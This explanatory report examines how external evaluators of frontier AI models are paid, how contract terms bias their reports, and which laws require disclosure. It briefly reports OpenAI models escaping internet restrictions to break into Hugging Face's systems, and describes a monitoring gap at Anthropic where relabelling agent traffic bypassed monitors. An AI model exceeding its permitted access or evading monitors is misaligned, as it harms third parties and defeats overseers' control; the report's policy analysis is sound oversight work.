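# Disclosure of payments to external AI evaluators: effects on regulators' information and on government testing

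## Who tests frontier AI models, who pays, and on what terms

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer, the company that builds and releases it, tests it in-house and often also lets an outside organisation, called an external evaluator, test it for dangerous capabilities and failing safeguards. The developer generally chooses the evaluator and in some cases pays it. Regulators then read the resulting reports. A disclosure rule would require the parties to reveal the payment terms to a regulator, the public or both. These terms include the amount, form, timing and conditions of what the evaluator receives, including computing credits, access to models and the prospect of further work. How much a regulator could learn from such a rule depends on the terms and the incentives they create for the evaluator.

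### Evaluations and audits

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Researchers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A developer may make the model refuse hacking requests from the general public if the tests reveal strong hacking skills, or postpone the release if they show the model lying.

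*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes several jobs that an outside evaluator may do. The evaluator may repeat the developer's own tests, for instance when the developer reports that a model falls just short of a danger threshold. It may investigate the same question with its own methods. Or it may add expertise and staff during a busy stretch of testing, in which case it works more like temporary staff for the developer than like a check on it. A regulator who reads only that a third party tested the model cannot tell which of these jobs it did.

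An audit checks whether a developer followed stated rules or procedures, and an auditor can complete one without testing any model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, for outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims and assessment of its systems and practices, based on confidential information. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, prefers to separate people who generate facts, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, from people who analyse evidence, much of which the developer produced. He doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills seem so different.

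Regulators depend on such reports because they mostly cannot examine the evidence themselves. Brundage and colleagues point out that many safety-relevant details are legitimately confidential and take expert judgement to interpret. The outsiders who do see them work under one-off contracts whose terms rarely become public. An assessor may therefore study private material and publish only a conclusion, which Shlegeris calls "evidence-laundering", though he does not mean it as an insult. Readers have to trust the assessor's judgement, so they have a reason to ask what might have biased it.

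Evaluation is an immature field, so a report from an evaluator who quietly picked an easier test would look a lot like an honest one. Alex Mallen, also of Redwood, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex.

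### Who does the testing, and whose money it is

Developers test their own models first. The standard objection is that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", as Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, said at a 2024 workshop that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy helped convene. Developers also use outside testers, but largely at their own discretion. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) quotes the companies' safety policies, in which Anthropic and Google DeepMind promise external evaluations "as appropriate" and OpenAI promises them when "available and feasible". Some laws and codes now call for more than these policies promise.

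Most outside evaluators are small nonprofits. One of them, the California-based METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), appears in more of the 2026 arrangements than any other. It says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, but critics, including former White House AI adviser David Sacks, question its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Redwood does some of the same work. Shlegeris writes that Redwood depends little on official relationships with developers, and that losing them would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat". SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, reviews developers' claims about chemical and biological weapons.

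Evaluators funded by philanthropy rather than by developers can still have a stake in their results. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, an essay written when an earlier generation of models was in use, Leicht observed that many prominent evaluators share funders with policy groups that campaign for mandatory evaluations, so the campaigners are in effect arguing for those evaluators' budgets. He also thought that alarming results win evaluators more attention. Neither point shows that any particular finding was wrong.

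Paid contractors are the newer and better-funded part of the market. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would work inside Anthropic to test its models and safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reported that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, while METR and others may try out parts of the same scheme with their own money. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reported that the deal is non-exclusive, and that Anthropic will bring in other evaluators and Accenture will do similar work for other developers.

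Some evaluators combine different arrangements. Gray Swan, a startup that ranks frontier models on their resistance to manipulation, says it funds its public assessments itself and keeps editorial control over them, but it also builds safety tests jointly with the chipmaker Nvidia. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that an Nvidia model was the most vulnerable in Gray Swan's test of hidden malicious instructions, with a 94.3% probability of compromise. This result offers some support for Gray Swan's independence, though one unflattering ranking is thin evidence.

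The remaining testers are government institutes. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models for dangerous capabilities, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has evaluated models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Neither needs fees from developers, but to test an unreleased model, both need the developer's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

### The embedded evaluators of 2026

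Until 2026, developers mostly gave outside evaluators remote access to a model shortly before release, and the evaluators sent it questions. An embedded evaluator instead works inside the company, usually in its offices, with roughly the access an employee has to internal systems, staff and documents. Charnock and colleagues argue that embedding evaluators is the only good way to examine how developers use AI internally. Their main example is a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models being tested internally got around their restrictions on internet access and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

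Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedded evaluators in an essay of 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised similar access. Later that month the heads of the large American AI companies signed a one-page White House accord that included independent evaluation but did not specify how to carry it out. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) noted that the pledges did not settle funding, depth of access or reporting lines.

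The main dispute was over publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had spoken of "editorial independence". Then Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, for fear of losing trade secrets. Anthropic answered that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full texts and said that it redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions. Reuters' sources are anonymous, but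 the companies conceded part of their account, and Reuters also saw an existing contract that lets a developer bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without its consent.

Ten days later, Anthropic was sorting evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can dispute in public. The top tier adds employee-like access, and in October METR was the only evaluator in it. OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements with four evaluators: METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models work covertly against their developers' intentions; Transluce; and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of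 models. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but judged that the access fell well short of what Altman had promised, because the agreements are short pilots that limit which staff the evaluators may talk to and give them no access to the company's internal messaging.

The table lists the terms of several of these engagements. Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* is the source for one of them, a pilot in which METR and Redwood examined OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents.

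| Engagement | Scale | What the developer supplies | Publication | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March | One person, three weeks | Access to part of its agent-monitoring systems | Public report by METR | Charnock and colleagues |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August (monitoring) | One researcher each, three weeks | Code, documents, some technical staff, OpenAI devices | Broad summary only; evaluators could not disclose redactions | Reuters |
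| METR and Redwood at OpenAI (Hugging Face incident) | Six days over three visits | Transcripts, more complete only on the last visit | Public report with OpenAI's redactions | Reuters |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Lowest-tier access | Needs approval | Reuters |
| METR at Anthropic, October | Six people | Hardware, office space, near-employee access | No veto on findings; narrow redactions that METR can question publicly | Reuters |
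| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Models, training checkpoints, tools, computing power | Two reports; no redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable | thezvi |

### What each term gives an evaluator reason to do

Most claims about the effects of these terms are inferred from incentives. Documented cases in which a term changed a report are rare, and the clearest one involves an evaluator that says it takes no money from developers.

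The simplest arrangement is a flat fee, under which the evaluator's income from a test does not depend on the result. But each further week of testing takes staff time and brings in no more money, so the evaluator has a reason to limit its work. If it notices something odd on the last day, it is financially better off not investigating. Payment by the day removes that incentive but gives the evaluator a reason to continue after the useful work is done.

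A contingent payment depends on the evaluation's result, either openly, as with a bonus for a clean report, or in effect. More than 100 researchers, in a public letter that AFP quotes, asked that embedded evaluators refuse any payment or other reward that depends on their findings. Less openly, a developer could withhold the last instalment until it accepts the report, or reduce the fee if the release date slips. Either term would give the evaluator a reason to avoid a dispute near the end of the work. Bug bounties, which software companies pay outsiders for each flaw they report, have the opposite effect, giving testers a reason to search hard and perhaps to exaggerate what they find. The letter's wording would also rule out bounties for embedded evaluators. A regulator who learns that a payment was contingent therefore also needs to know which outcome it depended on.

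An evaluator paid a flat fee can still have a financial stake in its findings if it hopes for repeat business. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that when developers can choose among evaluators, evaluators have an incentive to be lenient in order to win the next contract. The expected loss from an unfavourable report is the drop it causes in the chance of renewal, multiplied by the value of the future work. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator makes $50,000 of profit on the current job and expects $400,000 of profit from later jobs if the developer keeps it on. If an unfavourable report cuts the chance of renewal from 80% to 50%, the expected loss is 0.3 × $400,000 = $120,000, more than twice the profit on the current job, but the contract for that job would not show this.

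After investigating the Hugging Face incident, METR and Redwood said that their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report were influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from the redactions, their edits after OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing important to their conclusions, Reuters reported. They deserve credit for disclosing this influence, though it is a single case based on their own account of their motives. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, yet concern about evaluators' future access still affected how it wrote the report. A disclosure rule that covered only money would not have revealed that influence to a regulator.

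Computing credits and other help in kind fall between money and access. OpenAI supplies Apollo and Transluce with tools and computing power for its embedded assessments. Such help partly improves the quality of testing, because thorough testing takes a great deal of computation and a small nonprofit that had to buy it would run fewer tests. But credits cost the developer less than they are worth to the evaluator, and the developer can cut them off. They also limit how far an evaluator can search for failures. An evaluator with credits for a thousand runs has reason to spend them on tests that will certainly yield a publishable number, rather than look for a rare failure that might take fifty thousand runs to find. Credits also have no obvious price, so a form that records dollars received can miss them altogether.

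An evaluator who holds equity in a developer has a reason to avoid findings that would lower its valuation. With Anthropic and OpenAI seeking trillion-dollar valuations ahead of possible share listings, even a small holding could be worth more than years of fees. Kalkar and colleagues endorse a proposal that individuals should not evaluate a developer if they or their immediate family hold direct equity in it. They would also bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they test. The prospect of equity or a job creates much the same incentive as having it. According to a press report that thezvi relays, OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire declined. If Goodfire had been interested, disclosing its fees would not have revealed the largest reward it stood to gain. Charnock and colleagues suggest a cooling-off period before individual staff may join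 a developer they have assessed.

Time and access limit what an evaluator can find. Kalkar and colleagues cite complaints of "razor-thin" deadlines, which give evaluators reason to run existing tests rather than pursue unexpected leads. Both can depend heavily on the developer's goodwill. OpenAI planned two days for the Hugging Face investigation and agreed to more visits after the researchers flagged gaps in the data. Even then, the evaluators could not query the model involved and had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Access to staff is just as fragile. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, interviews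 are less useful to evaluators if staff fear the consequences of talking.

Limited access also makes scoring difficult, as Shlegeris describes. If an evaluator marks a developer down for withholding information, the developer can publicly say that the evaluator doesn't know what goes on inside the company. If the evaluator scores on its best guess instead, a developer with something to hide benefits from withholding it. Kalkar and colleagues would let evaluators return a finding of insufficient evidence. This seems the most honest option, but an evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason to use it sparingly.

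A developer's right to review or block publication gives the evaluator a reason to write what the developer will accept. A right to correct factual errors and remove genuine secrets does little harm. A right of approval does more, because the evaluator can foresee which sentences will cause trouble and may leave them out before anyone objects, leaving no record of a redaction. Secrets and evidence of risk also overlap, so the parties may disagree about what even a narrow right covers. In the OpenAI monitoring pilot, the company received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. Apollo's terms are better on this point because it can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. It cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently,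 but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to attest. Approval rights also let a developer use several evaluators and release only the most favourable report.

Anthropic's tiers combine several of these pressures. The company has said it will consider expanding SecureBio's access and publication rights after SecureBio finishes its current review. Promotion to a higher tier is therefore a reward that Anthropic grants after reading the evaluator's work. Anthropic says it starts new evaluators on tighter terms because they need time to learn how its models operate and to build a working relationship, which is reasonable enough. A carefully drafted disclosure rule would still have to cover promotion, even though it involves no payment.

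### The case for letting developers pay

Defenders of developer payment argue that testing is short of money. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC. Everyone now relies on a handful of small evaluators, and philanthropy has provided far less than the sums Anthropic and Accenture have announced. A ban on developer money today would probably mean less testing, at least until another source appeared. Defenders also argue that developers should pay for testing because they create the risk and profit from the product. Even critics of the present system accept this, and Kalkar and colleagues object only to developers choosing whom they pay. Anthropic itself says that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources.

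Developers also control access to their systems, and a direct contract can quickly give an evaluator valuable access. In March 2026 one METR researcher, working inside Anthropic, found that the company's monitoring covered only traffic labelled as coming from its coding tool. Anyone who changed a single setting could relabel an AI agent's activity and bypass the monitors entirely. Charnock and colleagues quote METR's view that some of the flaws it found would have been "highly non-obvious" without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. METR takes no money from AI companies, so the example shows the value of access agreed with a developer but provides little support for developers paying evaluators.

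The remaining defence against leniency is the evaluator's reputation. Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, told Reuters, "Evaluators are only useful if people can trust what they report". In the invented example above, leniency was worth $120,000 to the evaluator. If being exposed as lenient would cost it $2 million in lost business, honesty is more profitable once the chance of exposure exceeds 6%. That threshold would be low for an evaluator with many clients and a public that can check its work. But the market for frontier evaluation has only a few large buyers, who may not punish leniency at all, and much of the evidence stays inside the developer's offices. The chance of exposure then depends on whether an accident happens in public, or whether somebody else with sufficient access tests the same model again.

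## What current rules require to be disclosed

None of the main AI laws in force requires developers or evaluators to disclose what an evaluation cost. California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already apply to frontier developers, and both lead them to report whether outsiders helped test a model. Newer laws in Illinois and California restrict how auditors earn money, but their main provisions take effect between 2027 and 2029. A bill in the US Congress comes closest to requiring payment disclosure, since it would make some assessors report their funding sources and revenue.

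These texts contain four duties that are easy to confuse: stating that an evaluator took part, declaring conflicts of interest, avoiding certain payments, and revealing the payment terms. In a hypothetical case, a developer announces that an outside organisation spent three weeks testing its model. The organisation's report discloses that one tester's husband owns shares in the developer, and the contract offers no bonus for a clean result. The two parties have met the first three duties, but a regulator still doesn't know that the fee was $600,000, that half of it was payable only if the report arrived before the launch date, or that the developer added $200,000 of computing credits.

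### Reporting that an outsider took part

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to METR's summary of frontier AI laws, updated in July 2026, such a company must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement.

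"Extent" is vague here. A developer might well comply by stating that two outside organisations tested the model's hacking skills, and it could write the same sentence whether the testers were unpaid critics or well-paid consultancies. SB 53 also requires each large developer to publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risk and works with third parties. The commitments in the framework are legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Nothing obliges a developer to promise in its framework to publish its evaluators' fees, but one that did would have to keep the promise.

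New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, adds no requirements on this point. It requires a more detailed framework than SB 53 and faster reporting of safety incidents (within 72 hours instead of 15 days), but METR otherwise treats the two laws as largely the same.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Signing is optional, but developers that don't sign must show compliance by other adequate means. Under Appendix 3.5, a signatory should engage independent external evaluators for each new frontier model, unless the model counts as "similarly safe or safer", and at least every six months for its most capable models. It should also give evaluators adequate access, information, staff, time and computing power. The recommended testing period is at least twenty business days. The Code thus encourages developers to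 give evaluators valuable resources, but METR's summary of the Code mentions no duty to record what those resources are worth.

The signatory sends a model report to the European AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, before the model reaches the EU market. The report describes any involvement of independent evaluators. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk. METR's list of the report's contents includes neither the evaluator's fee nor the contract. European regulators are still better placed than Californian ones because they learn of the evaluator before the release, rather than at the same time as everyone else. The Act also lets the Commission request further information from a developer to check its compliance. The Commission could try to obtain a contract that way, though a developer might dispute that the price is relevant.

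Voluntary promises do little to fill the gap in disclosure rules. The White House accord of September 2026 left the details of independent evaluation open, including any disclosure of payment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for third-party evaluations, binds only those who adopt it.

### Conflicts of interest and forbidden payments

The Illinois General Assembly went further with its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which the governor signed in July 2026. Illinois was the first state to require third-party audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), which finds the law otherwise very similar to California's and New York's. From 1 January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party every year to check its compliance. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the audit's results. Neither side may have a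 financial interest in the other. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

These payment rules cover the auditor, not the organisations that test the models. METR describes the audit as procedural, with the auditor checking whether the developer wrote, published and followed its framework, not whether its models are safe. The audit clause would not stop a developer from paying a separate evaluator a bonus for finding no dangerous capabilities, and the developer's transparency report would have to state only the extent to which evaluators were involved. The Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a prosecutor might argue that hiding such a bonus made a safety claim misleading. That case would be hard to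 make from silence alone, especially as the Act protects statements made reasonably and in good faith.

The Act does not define "financial interest", which leaves room for argument even about auditors. Shares in the developer surely count, but the hope of being rehired the next year probably doesn't, because the Act provides for developers to hire and pay an auditor every year. Replacing an auditor for being strict also doesn't clearly make payment for the completed audit depend on its result. An Illinois auditor could therefore still expect to lose future work over an unfavourable report, even under a contract that fully complied with the payment clause.

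The audit report must name the people who took part and list their conflicts of interest. For the firm that employs them, the report need only describe the procedures for managing conflicts. It would therefore disclose a lead auditor's shares in the developer, but might not disclose that the developer provides half of the firm's income.

California's AB 1405, which became law in September 2026, regulates AI auditors. It requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of auditors by January 2029, after which only registered auditors may conduct covered audits. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the legislature's official digest of the law. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, and they may not take on an audit if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence.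 Earlier versions would also have barred auditors from joining a client within 12 months of an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final digest contains neither restriction, so an auditor could apparently negotiate for a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor gives the audit report to the client. The report includes a signed statement that the audit followed the law, but the digest of the final law describes no duty to send the state a copy. An earlier version would have required the agency to keep certain reports for as long as the auditor stayed enrolled, plus ten years, but the final digest doesn't mention this requirement. The agency will publish information that auditors supply when they enroll, and the public will be able to report misconduct, but neither measure requires anyone besides the auditor and client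 to have seen the contract.

SB 813, which California enacted on the same day, creates state-designated assessors called independent verification organisations, or IVOs. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary, and no developer has to hire an IVO. An IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that tie payment to the results. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, also makes an audit to a recognised standard relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from AI, so a favourable audit could be worth money to the developer in court. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reports that an earlier version would have presumed that developers of certified models had taken reasonable care, which would have made a favourable audit worth more. Dropping that presumption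 probably reduced the incentive to look for a lenient assessor.

Outside AI, the EU's Digital Services Act regulates a similar relationship between companies and the auditors they pay. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor's fee may not depend on the result. The auditor may not have sold the company other services connected with the audited matters in the previous 12 months, must promise not to do so in the next 12, and must step aside after ten consecutive years. Delegated Regulation 2024/436 sets out how auditors carry out and report this work. Article 37 itself requires the audit report to include a declaration of interests, but not the fee.

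The limits on other services address an incentive that Illinois covers mainly through the phrase "financial interest". The ten-year limit does much less to address the incentive created by repeat business, because an auditor in its first year could still lose up to nine later audits.

### The rules that come closest to revealing the money

SB 813 does not expressly require IVOs to disclose their fees, but the Government Operations Agency can hardly apply the law's market-rate clause, which concerns whether an IVO charges a reasonable market price, unless it sees some prices. With so few frontier developers and evaluators, there may not be much of a market to compare with. Applicants must supply enough information to show that they meet the agency's criteria, together with any documents the agency needs to verify it. The agency has until January 2028 to write these requirements and could ask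 for contracts, so whether IVOs have to disclose payments will depend largely on what the agency requires in an application.

A designated IVO reports every year to the agency and the legislature, and must describe any changes in its governance policies or funding sources that bear on its independence. An IVO that began taking most of its money from one developer after designation would presumably have to report this, but one that had done so from the start would have no change to report, and the regulator would have to find the dependence in the original application. The IVO may redact its report to protect trade secrets if it explains the redaction.

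The *FRONTIER Act*, a US House bill by Representative Obernolte (text dated 22 July 2026), would create two separate systems. Large developers would hire an auditor every year to check whether they followed their own frameworks, under payment rules almost identical to those in Illinois. Very large developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also hire a federally licensed IVO to assess whether their safety measures were adequate.

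Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have to issue rules on licensed IVOs' conflicts of interest and "funding transparency", including reports on their funding sources and revenue. Officers signing an assessment would certify that it was free of conflicts, as defined in those rules. The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence if a material change compromised its independence from the AI industry.

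Suppose, again hypothetically, that an IVO reports $20 million in revenue, $15 million of it from one developer. The Under Secretary would learn that three-quarters of the IVO's income came from one client, which a contract for a single assessment could not show. But the $15 million might cover one assessment or six, and the report would not show whether the developer had withheld an instalment until the draft was to its liking. The bill leaves the level of detail to the regulations. If they required only total revenue and a list of funders, the Under Secretary would not learn the developer's share.

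Illinois will collect some financial information about developers. From January 2027, large developers must file a disclosure statement. If a developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company or did so in the previous five years. This would reveal an auditor with a large stake, but 5% of a company valued at $1 trillion is worth $50 billion, so an auditor or a member of its staff could hold billions of dollars in shares without being named. The no-financial-interest rule would still forbid the auditing firm to hold the shares, but the state would have to detect the breach in some other way.

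The table compares the AI laws and the bill.

| Rule and start | Who reports what about the outsider | To whom, and when | Limits on payment | Fee or contract included? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, since January 2026 | Developer: extent of evaluators' involvement | Public, at or before release | None listed | No | METR |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developer: extent of evaluators' involvement | Public, at or before release | None listed | No | METR |
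| EU Code of Practice, since August 2025 | Developer: any involvement of independent evaluators | AI Office, before market release; public summary where necessary | None listed | No | METR |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from January 2028 | Auditor: methods, staff and their conflicts | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to the state within 30 days | No pay tied to results; no financial interest either way | No | Illinois General Assembly |
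| California SB 813, criteria due by January 2028 | IVO: changes in relevant funding and governance | State agency and legislature, yearly | Market rates; no pay tied to results | Not expressly | GovBuddy |
| California AB 1405, registry due by January 2029 | Auditor: registration details and a signed report | Details to the state agency, report to the client | No interest likely to impair independence | None in the official digest | CalMatters |
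| FRONTIER Act (bill), yearly audits | Auditor: methods, staff and their conflicts | Developer, which publishes a redacted copy and sends it to federal officials within 30 days | No pay tied to results; no financial interest either way | No | US House of Representatives |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), licensed IVOs | IVO: funding sources and revenue | Under Secretary, on a schedule still to be set | Left to regulations | Depends on regulations | US House of Representatives |

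### Publishing the terms or giving them to the regulator alone

Even if an audit report included the fee, regulators might not see it. In Illinois the developer keeps the full report for as long as it deploys a frontier model, plus five years. The state receives a redacted copy. If officials ask for access, the developer may still apply its redactions, but must describe and justify them as far as secrecy allows. The same Act exempts any unredacted audit report the state holds from public-records requests. The legislature evidently foresaw that officials might obtain a full copy, but the audit provisions give them no clear right to one.

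Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO would send its assessment to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not edit the official version first. Federal officials could demand the unredacted report and its supporting materials. The public would get a redacted version within 30 days, and officials who thought a redaction too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it. The Digital Services Act similarly lets the company remove confidential information from the published audit report but gives regulators the complete one.

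There are decent reasons to keep parts of an evaluator's contract confidential. A contract for embedded evaluation may describe an unreleased model, its expected completion date, and the internal systems the evaluator can access. Competitors could use the plans for the model, and attackers could use the list of systems. If Anthropic had published a contract naming the monitoring systems that METR reviewed in March 2026, someone else might have found the same vulnerability before the company fixed it.

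These reasons apply much less to the price. Knowing that a fee was $600,000 would not help an attacker, and a developer could redact the technical annex and leave the payment clauses legible. Developers would probably reply that a negotiated price is itself a trade secret. Illinois permits redactions "necessary to protect" trade secrets, so a law meant to reveal fees would have to settle in advance whether they qualify.

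Secrecy about prices also affects bargaining. An evaluator might, for example, charge a large developer $300,000 for a set of tests and a small one $120,000. If both prices became public, the large developer would ask for the lower one, and the evaluator might end the discount to protect itself. In a market with only a few large buyers, published fees could also help those buyers settle on a low price without discussing it. But a small nonprofit negotiating its first contract with a trillion-dollar company has little idea what others charge, and publication would help it ask for enough to do the work properly. It is hard to say which effect would be larger without data on fees, which are mostly secret.

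Disclosure to the regulator alone avoids most of these drawbacks. Officials could read the whole contract, including the computing credits and the conditions on the final instalment, and compare one evaluator's terms across several developers. But customers, insurers and foreign governments also rely on evaluations, and they would have to trust that the regulator had read the contracts and would act on what it found. In Illinois the reports go to the attorney general and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency, neither of which is an obvious place to find specialists in evaluation contracts. The press has provided some of the most useful information about contract terms so far, including Reuters' account of a developer's control over publication.

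A compromise would give the regulator the full contract and the public a short statement of who paid, whether any payment depended on the findings or on the developer's acceptance of the report, what the developer supplied in kind, and who could block publication. The statement could give the developer's share of the evaluator's income as a range, such as 10% to 50%, instead of an exact fee. This would keep most bargaining secrets private while revealing the terms most likely to bias a report. But the range would hide how much the evaluator depends on the developer. An evaluator that gets 11% of its income from the developer could probably survive losing that client, while one that gets 49% might have to dismiss half its staff.

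Confidential disclosures also need protection under public-records law. Illinois exempts full audit reports and the auditor's notes and work papers, but does not mention the auditor's contract. The FRONTIER Act would exempt assessment reports and supporting materials that the Under Secretary receives under its verification section. Funding reports would come under a different section, so that exemption might not cover them, although the general federal exemption for confidential commercial information might. An evaluator unsure whether a contract will stay confidential has a reason to put its most awkward terms elsewhere.

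## What a regulator can infer from a passing report

A regulator who has read the evaluator's contract must still decide how far to believe the evaluator's report. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives a way to work this out:

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) / P(pass)

The vertical bar means "given", so the left-hand side is the probability that a model is dangerous given that it passed. It depends on how often dangerous models pass, how common they are to begin with, and how often models pass overall. Payment terms mainly affect how often dangerous models pass, since an evaluator who gains from a pass will probably let more of them through.

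No study appears to have measured how often evaluators on different terms pass dangerous frontier models, so the pass rates and numbers of models in the worked examples below are invented.

### A hundred models

Suppose that 20 of 100 new models are dangerous and 80 are safe. Half of each kind go to evaluators paid a flat fee, who pass 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones. The other half go to evaluators on contingent payment, meaning they earn more if the model passes. These evaluators pass 95% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones.

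| Payment terms | Safe models that pass | Dangerous models that pass | Chance that a passing model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | 36 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 2/38 = 5.3% |
| Contingent payment | 38 of 40 | 7 of 10 | 7/45 = 15.6% |
| Unknown to the regulator | 74 of 80 | 9 of 20 | 9/83 = 10.8% |

Before any test, a model had a 20% chance of being dangerous. A pass from an evaluator paid a flat fee cuts that to about 5%, while a pass under contingent payment barely changes it. A regulator who cannot tell which terms applied has to use 10.8% for every model that passes, which is too harsh on models tested for a flat fee and too lenient on those tested under contingent payment.

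Disclosure doesn't change any test results in this example, so nine dangerous models pass either way. With disclosure, the regulator learns that seven of the nine are among the 45 models whose evaluators had a stake in the outcome. Suppose it clears only models with less than a 10% chance of being dangerous. Without the payment terms, it must hold back all 83 models that passed, including 74 safe ones. If it knows the terms, it can clear 38 and examine the other 45 more closely, though two of the 38 are dangerous.

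The payment terms matter much less when a model fails. Of the 12 models that flat-fee evaluators fail, 8 (67%) are dangerous, compared with 3 of the 5 (60%) that the other evaluators fail.

The percentages also depend on the assumption that a fifth of models are dangerous. If only 5% were, a pass would leave a 1.2% chance of danger under a flat fee and 3.7% under contingent payment. Both figures are far lower, but the second is still about three times the first. The pass rates are a harder problem, because the regulator needs to know them and no contract contains them. It would have to estimate them, perhaps by re-testing some of the models itself. Until then, it can sort reports into more and less trustworthy groups but can only guess how much to discount each.

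The even split between evaluators is also doubtful. A developer that suspects its model is dangerous has a reason to prefer an evaluator whose payment depends on a pass. If 15 of the 20 dangerous models went to evaluators on contingent payment, a model they passed would have a 21.6% chance of being dangerous, compared with 2.7% for a model passed by a flat-fee evaluator. The regulator would then learn something about the developer's opinion of its model as well as the evaluator's incentives.

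Whether a party's choice of test reveals what it knows depends on what the results cost to produce. *Costly Persuasion by a Partially Informed Sender* (Jiang, 2024) models a party with some private information, such as a drug company, that picks a public test to persuade a regulator. If good news is not much costlier to produce than bad news, confident parties choose more informative tests, and the choice reveals what they know. If good news is sufficiently costlier, confident and doubtful parties may all choose the same test, in which case the regulator learns nothing from the choice. Frontier AI testing could well be the second case, because a run with good news, in which the model fails to break into a system, may use up its whole computing budget, whereas a run in which the model succeeds can stop early.

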